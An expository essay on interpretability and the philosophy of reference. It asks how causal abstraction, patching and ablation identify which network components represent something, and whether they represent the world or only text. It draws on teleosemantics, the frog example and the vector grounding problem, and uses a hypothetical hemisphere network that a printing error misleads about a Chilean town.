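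The one exception was an algorithm for the matching task that first copies the whole of the first item. It scored only about 50% with every mapping, so the experiments do not show that researchers can easily fit *any* algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mapping was too small for this one.

The untrained models are a serious problem for using a match as evidence of reference. An untrained model cannot choose the right name, so it has no success for reference to explain. The match must come from the mapping, which finds activations that happen to make the model produce the required name.

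Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even very small networks can have more than one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, several algorithms that matched the same network, and several subspaces that matched the same algorithm. The last result matters most for choosing a vehicle, because even if we know which algorithm a network follows, we may not be able to tell which part of the network corresponds to each variable.

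### When removing a component changes nothing

Tests can also miss components that represent something. Suppose a hemisphere network answers according to the sum of two units, each of which is $+1$ for northern cities and $-1$ for southern ones. If we set either unit to zero, the other still gives the right answer for every city, so each looks unnecessary. Another network might have a main unit and a backup unit that stays at zero unless the main unit is zero, and then takes over.

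| Change while the network processes Oslo | Both units active | Second unit is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first unit to 0 | North | North |
| Set the second unit to 0 | North | North |
| Set both units to 0 | Guess | Guess |
| Give the first unit Lima's value | Guess | South |

Ablating one unit at a time reveals nothing about either network. Patching is more informative here because it gives the first unit a misleading value instead of removing its value.

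GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads then copied the name. Eight of the 26 heads in their explanation are backups. The researchers could still identify the name movers because path patching changed each head's direct contribution to the output without letting the other heads respond. Makelov and colleagues mention a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found similar backup behaviour in large language models.

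Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability researchers should expect to miss causes, because they test what would have happened if a component had been different. If two components are each sufficient for an effect, the effect doesn't depend on either one alone, so the tests may miss both. He also pointed out that even if $B$ depends on $A$ and the output depends on $B$, changing $A$ may not change the output. We therefore can't always establish a whole mechanism by testing each link separately.

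One remedy is to remove components in combination, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

We can exclude a dormant direction from reference and still treat a backup head as a possible vehicle, even though neither does much when the network runs normally. They come to affect the output in different ways. When the name movers are missing, a backup head uses existing connections to find Mary's name in the sentence and copy it. The dormant unit $b$ becomes $-1$ only because our patch moved it.

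### What should we require of a mapping?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts much of Sutter and colleagues' conclusion. It leans toward the view that a network implements any algorithm that abstracts it, even under a complicated mapping, because we can use the mapping to control the network. A *good* explanation, however, should also help us predict what the network will do on new inputs.

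The paper illustrates this with the algorithm for comparing two pairs of digits, in which $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each pair matches. A different circuit could also compute whether the first two digits match but never use the result, and instead compute the final answer from all four digits in a single step. We can still match this circuit to the algorithm by defining $B_2$ as 1 whenever $B_1$ equals the final answer. But to set $B_1$ without changing $B_2$, we would have to replace the circuit's rule for computing its answer.

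Suppose a child has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces in this way, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she follows the original algorithm, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows, but we have no such reason to expect success if she uses the single-step rule. The paper cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located by linear mappings helped predict how well language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price falls between two others might be tested on prices in Turkish lira.

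Requiring generalisation is independently justified, because reference is supposed to explain success on new data, and a mapping that fits only the inputs used to find it cannot explain that. But new inputs of the same kind are not a demanding enough test, since Sutter and colleagues also measured accuracy on examples they had not used to find the mapping. The new inputs must differ from the original examples in ways that would expose a mapping that depends on details of those examples.

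We could also limit how complex a mapping may be. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a complex probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, and others counting the information needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate never produced an agreed limit, and that causal abstraction now has the same problem.

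A better reason than convenience for allowing only linear mappings is that attention heads and MLP layers begin by applying linear operations to the running total, so they can pick out a linearly encoded variable in one step. No single component of the model carries out the long nonlinear translations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Like Harding's restriction on probes, this reason concerns what the network itself can use. Sutter and colleagues' results for Pythia support it, because linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training.

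However, several layers together can compute nonlinear functions, so we cannot assume that every representation is linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. It adds that nobody has found a variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model. That is weak evidence that none exist, because most searches have used linear mappings. Linearity is also not enough to establish that a component represents a variable, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in the MLP layer is linear.

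Joshi and colleagues instead suggest making claims more precise. They say researchers should state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions their claim relies on, and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. They compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We cannot tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Barez and colleagues also call for common standards and propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

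For GPT-2, such a claim might be that patching a particular direction after layer 8 usually changes which name the model prefers when the two sentences differ only in the order of the names. This claim allows for other vehicles. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction after layer 8 by calculating which change would most affect the name movers' attention. Its cosine similarity to the first was about 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, and patching it reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5%. We might count the two as approximations to one vehicle or as two overlapping vehicles, but either way they carry the same information to the same heads.

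Several vehicles can represent the same thing, just as two copies of a map both represent Manhattan. It is more worrying when the candidates support different accounts of what a network represents, as when one mapping finds a comparison of the last two digits in a circuit and another finds only the final answer. Generalisation and limits on complexity can help us choose between such accounts without requiring us to assume there is only one vehicle.

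The justification for Joshi and colleagues' proposal applies equally to any causal claim, whether or not it concerns representation. But the proposal limits what researchers may claim, not what a component refers to. A direction in GPT-2 does not start or stop representing the order of the names when someone thinks of a new test, just as one of the filings was magnetised before anyone used a magnet.

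## From a tested component to a particular thing in the world

Once we know which component of a network represents something, we still need to work out what it refers to. Philosophers have often discussed this problem using the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves past a frog, certain cells in its retina fire and it shoots out its tongue. In a frog's normal surroundings, the small dark thing is usually a fly, and flies are food. So the cells' firing might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

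Which firings are mistakes depends on which of these contents they have. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, the cells were right if their firing means "small dark moving thing", but wrong if it means "fly" or "food".

### What the frog's signal means

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection can't determine whether the firing of a frog's cells represents flies or little black things if the two always went together in the frog's history. Shea disagrees, because selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because the things they caught were nutritious, not because they were little and black. The correlation between the cells' firing and little black things could still explain the frogs' success, but only if we add that little black things near frogs tend to be nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the success without this addition,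 so "nutritious flying object" is a better candidate for the content. The same argument excludes the pattern of light on the frog's retina, even though the firing may correlate more closely with that pattern than with flies.

Shea also relies on explanation to exclude background conditions. The firing doesn't mean "there is a fly here, and gravity is normal", because causal explanations capture what many events have in common and leave out most of what each event depended on. This is true of the explanations we normally give, but the argument assumes a solution to the problem of causal selection without providing one.

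"Food" seems too general a content for the frog's signal, because frogs catch other prey in other ways, and giving all the signals involved the same content would hide the differences. But Shea can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he doesn't think we should expect a definite answer for such a simple mechanism. Systems that do more can have more definite contents. Some animals, for example, learn to pick the more numerous of two collections, whatever the collections contain. Number explains their success in all these cases, so their internal states represent number and not total surface area, which only sometimes correlates with number.

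Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that this way of choosing a content depends on what theorists want from an explanation. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make the cells fire. These relations are all objective, and Egan sees no sense in which one is more direct than the others. The explanation in terms of nutrition seems more direct only because we have already described the frog's success as getting nutrients. We prefer it because it is simple and transparent, but if content is supposed to be found in nature, our preferences can't determine what a frog's cells represent.

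But there does seem to be a difference here that doesn't depend on our preferences. Suppose we could alter a fly after the frog has begun to strike. If we painted it white, it would be just as good a meal, but if we replaced it with a pellet of the same size and colour, the frog would go hungry. Being small and dark explains why the frog strikes in the first place, while being food explains why striking benefits the frog.

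Our interests may still determine which of these we want to explain. Karen Neander argues that the corresponding cells in toads represent moving wormlike things, since those are what the cells respond to. This content is useful to a scientist who wants to know how toads detect prey. Shea objects that such content can't explain why a toad does badly when it moves somewhere full of little dark moving things that aren't food. Anyone who defines reference by its role in explaining success has already sided with Shea. Egan could reasonably say that this definition itself reflects an interest.

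### A misplaced town

The hemisphere network, whose component $h$ is $+1$ for northern cities and $-1$ for southern ones, raises the same problem. Suppose the network learned to answer "north" or "south" by predicting the next word in texts about cities. Nearly every city in the texts has either all or none of three properties: it lies north of the equator, it has summer in July, and the texts call it northern. So $h = +1$ could represent any of the three.

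Suppose that every text about one small town in southern Chile repeats an old printing error that puts it in the northern hemisphere. For this town, $h$ is $+1$ and the network outputs "north".

| What $h = +1$ might mean | Is it correct about the town? |
|---|---|
| The town lies north of the equator | No |
| The town has summer in July | No |
| The texts call the town northern | Yes |

If success means predicting the texts, the network succeeded and we have no reason to think that $h$ was wrong. If success means being right about places, the network failed, and the natural explanation is that $h$ misrepresented the town. Suppose the texts cover 1,000 towns and misplace only this one. A network that follows them gets 1,000 towns right by the first standard and 999 by the second. Although the scores are almost the same, the choice of standard determines whether $h$ refers to a property of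 towns or of texts.

On teleosemantic theories, training sets the standard, so we can't just pick the one we like. This network's training rewarded it for matching the texts, so Shea's argument about the frog seems to support using the texts as the standard. The correlation between $h$ and what the texts say explains the network's success directly, whereas its correlation with latitude explains that success only if we add that writers usually get hemispheres right.

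Another of Shea's examples supports this. A rainforest frog spawns in small pools of water, nearly all inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the plants' appearance, smell and usual locations. The plants explain the patterns in what the frog senses, but spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, so Shea concludes that the frog represents water and not pitcher plants. Geography has the same role as the plants for a network that only predicts text, because it explains the patterns in the texts, but a prediction succeeds whenever the next word matches.

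The town doesn't help us choose between latitude and summer in July, since $h$ is wrong about both. Given the Earth's present tilt, every town with a summer in July lies north of the equator. So outside the tropics, no foil can separate the two, and patching $h$ from one town to another always swaps both.

The network would work just as well if it printed "A" and "B", and we could then take both $h$ and the letters to be about seasons. So the word "north" does not by itself settle the matter in favour of latitude. Shea discusses a similar case, a brain system that judges whether a display of dots is mainly red. One of its states could mean either that most of the dots are red or that the overall density of colour is mainly red, and another state, which indicates what will earn a reward, has the same ambiguity. We have to interpret both states in terms of the number of dots or both in terms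 of density, which leaves two consistent interpretations.

We could still prefer the property that explains success more directly. That would be latitude if the network's task is to name hemispheres, and summer in July if its task is to tell travellers what to pack. But Egan's objection is stronger here than it was for the frog. We could separate being a fly from being dark by imagining a fly painted white, but to separate latitude from the timing of the seasons, we would have to imagine the Earth tilted the other way.

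### Altering the network, the text and the world

Setting $h$ to $-1$ for the misplaced town makes the network answer "south", but we would expect this whether $h$ is about latitude, seasons or texts. The Othello experiments have the same limitation. The researchers changed only the network's states, so we can't tell from the results whether those states refer to a board or to a pattern in lists of moves.

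Altering the input can show what $h$ responds to. Suppose the network also accepts descriptions of towns. If adding "it snows there every July" changes $h$, $h$ is sensitive to clues about seasons. But this doesn't settle what $h$ represents, just as knowing that the frog's cells are sensitive to darkness didn't settle what they represent.

We can also correct the printing error in the training texts and train the network again. The value of $h$ for the town should then become $-1$, although the town hasn't moved. The same change would occur if $h$ referred to places and the texts were the network's only source of information about them, so it doesn't prove that $h$ refers to what is written in the texts.

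Changing the world after training does not change $h$, because the network receives only text. But such a change can separate candidates that always went together in training, such as the street corner T and the matching node in TaxiGPT's street graph. Suppose the city builds a new street just south of T and nobody updates the graph. A taxi that drives north to the next intersection will now stop at the new crossing, but the same move on the graph still leads to T. If $u_T$ becomes active, its activation is correct if it represents the node and incorrect if it represents the corner. This tells us what would count as an error on each interpretation, but we still need a standard of success to decide which interpretation is correct.

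If Lima had been north of the equator, writers would have said so, and training on their text would have made $h$ equal $+1$ for Lima. So $h$ depends on where Lima is, through what people write. We can't run this experiment, but the dependence is a reason to think $h$ carries information about places as well as words.

### Can a language model refer to anything beyond text?

The misplaced town illustrates a general problem about language models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without people to interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each unfamiliar string of characters would lead only to others. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face a version of this problem because they compute with vectors that seem to connect only with other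 vectors and with text.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and replies to both castaways. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways might never notice. Even so, it is hard to believe that the octopus's signal for "coconut" is about coconuts.

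Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them connect a word to sensations and movements, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of knowledge. These all connect representations with other representations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only the fifth, referential grounding, which connects a word to the thing itself, can solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

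According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions derived from teleosemantics. The state must have a suitable causal relation to something in the world, so that it carries information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The paper argues that language models can meet both conditions.

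The information condition is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their texts carry information about it. It doesn't seem to matter that this information reaches language models indirectly. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a blog post about the paper, we also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, instruments and other people.

For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they prefer accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which help the model give true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry, and so acquire the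 function of carrying it.

Whether this works for the misplaced town depends on how people check the answers. Someone who has been there will reject "north", and training will push $h$ towards $-1$. If $h$ stays at $+1$, it is wrong by the standard used in training. But someone who looks the town up in the misprinted texts will approve of "north". By the argument used to choose texts over latitude, $h$ might then refer to what people approve of.

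A defender could reply that children also learn words partly through adults' approval, and we don't conclude that a child's thoughts about dogs are about whatever adults call dogs. That's fair, but a child can also find out that a dog bites, regardless of what adults say. The case for reference to the world is stronger when something other than opinion determines whether an answer succeeds, as when a model writes a program and the training procedure runs it.

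A state can also persist through fine-tuning without helping the model. If nobody asks about hemispheres, $h$ may survive simply because nothing changes it. To apply the argument to a particular component, we would need evidence that fine-tuning preserved or strengthened it because it led to better answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning, especially in tightly constrained domains such as board games. A network predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the board. But this may not tell us much about towns. Text can be wrong about a town, whereas the list of moves in the Othello network's training data determines where every disc is, so following the text never conflicts with being right about the board.

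Coelho Mollo and Millière's view implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network that learned to continue such recordings would connect words with sights and movements, but like a language model it would be predicting data that people had produced. Attaching a language model to a robot wouldn't help either, unless the robot's successes and failures shaped the model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is starting to happen in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and actions.

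They also make two concessions that weaken the conclusion. The best theory of content for networks may differ substantially from these theories, which philosophers developed for animals. Even if networks' states have contents, those contents may not match any human concept. For example, $h$ might track a mixture of latitude, climate and writers' habits that helps with prediction but has no name in English.

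### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that causes and history matter, but argues against treating reference as a single link between a representation and a thing. Someone who can refer to Paris can also distinguish it from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, and accept correction if she says it is the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. People's profiles for Paris differ, but they overlap enough for conversation.

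Language models have never seen Paris, but the texts they learn from contain many traces of these profiles. Rhee argues that training turns the traces into numerical patterns spread across many weights and activations, and that context determines which parts of a profile become active. A model can then have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on people's dealings with the world. On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single component that refers to Paris. A component like $h$ would at most contribute one property to a town's profile.

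However, a profile doesn't explain why it belongs to one thing and not another. In the network's profile of the misplaced town, the town is small and northern, and the rest of the profile might happen to fit a town in Norway. If the network referred to whatever fitted the profile best, it would be referring to the Norwegian town and would be right about it. It seems much more natural to say it is wrong about the Chilean one. Rhee describes a profile as a set of routes that converge on an entity, but we still need to know what makes them converge on this entity rather than another.

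The history of a word's use explains what the word refers to, but doesn't by itself explain what a network component refers to. Rhee discusses Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argued in 2024 that the words language models learn from already have a history of referring to things. The name of the Chilean town refers to it because people have used the name for it, even if everything they wrote about it is false. But a photocopier can also reproduce the name, and nobody thinks that any part of the photocopier refers to the town.

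### Information and use

Philosophers often explain a state's content either by the information it carries or by how a system uses it. An example in David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* suggests why we might need both. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The state that represents 60 degrees varies with the room's temperature, so information seems to explain its content. The setting of 70 stays the same however cold the room gets, and it counts as a goal because of how the thermostat uses it.

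The two sources can also conflict. For the frog, information seems to favour "small dark moving thing", because such things make the cells fire, while use favours "food", because food makes striking worthwhile. For the misplaced town, information favours the texts, because $h$ follows them when they disagree with geography. Use doesn't clearly favour either, because the network only produces a word. A traveller could use that word to choose a coat, but that would be the traveller's use of the answer, not the network's use of $h$.

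Neither source is very demanding. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected that the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers tune until it works, would meet their selection condition. Chalmers could accept this, since he is willing to say that thermostats have representations and goals in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. But then showing that a network's component refers to something tells us less about the network than we might have thought.

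Chalmers also points out that we need to know more than which concepts are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know the whole proposition, we may not know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or merely supposes it. Similarly, a language model might represent the Chilean town as northern only because someone has asked what an old guidebook says. In that case, $h$ could refer to the hemisphere even if the model isn't wrong about the town.

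*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes searching for such attitudes by listing the functions typical of a belief or a desire and then checking whether an internal state performs them. It holds that interpretability also needs evidence from behaviour. Chalmers notes that philosophers have also disagreed about what evidence to use when interpreting people. Donald Davidson asked how we could interpret a stranger from scratch using only facts about behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Behaviour would clearly help in the case of the town. If the model answers "north" when asked about the guidebook but recommends a warm coat for a visit in July, it probably places the town in the correct hemisphere.

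### Doing without a theory of reference

The philosopher Andrew Richmond proposes that representational explanations don't need a theory of the representation relation, the relation between a state and what it represents. On this view, a researcher could say that $u_T$ represents the intersection T, and use this description to predict and steer TaxiGPT, without explaining what makes the description true.

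Egan's account of content suggests how this could work. She holds that saying a cell represents edges is shorthand for saying that its activity reliably correlates with edges in normal conditions. The cell and the correlation explain the animal's behaviour, and the label is a convenient way to draw attention to them. Shea thinks that someone who accepts all the facts in his theory and rejects only the word "representation" has conceded everything he needs. Egan denies that the disagreement is only about a word, because the facts explain the behaviour whether or not we add that the cell has content.

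Many researchers could accept this and lose little, since edits to TaxiGPT work equally well whatever we think about reference. But someone who claims that $h$ refers to latitude is also claiming that "what the texts say" is a wrong answer, and it is hard to see what could make that true without a representation relation. The Chilean town is southern, but the texts call it northern. We could accurately say either that $h$ is in its usual state for northern towns or that it is in its usual state for towns that the texts call northern. A traveller who complained that the network was mistaken about the town would be right by her own standard, but she would have learned nothing more about what $h$ refers to.
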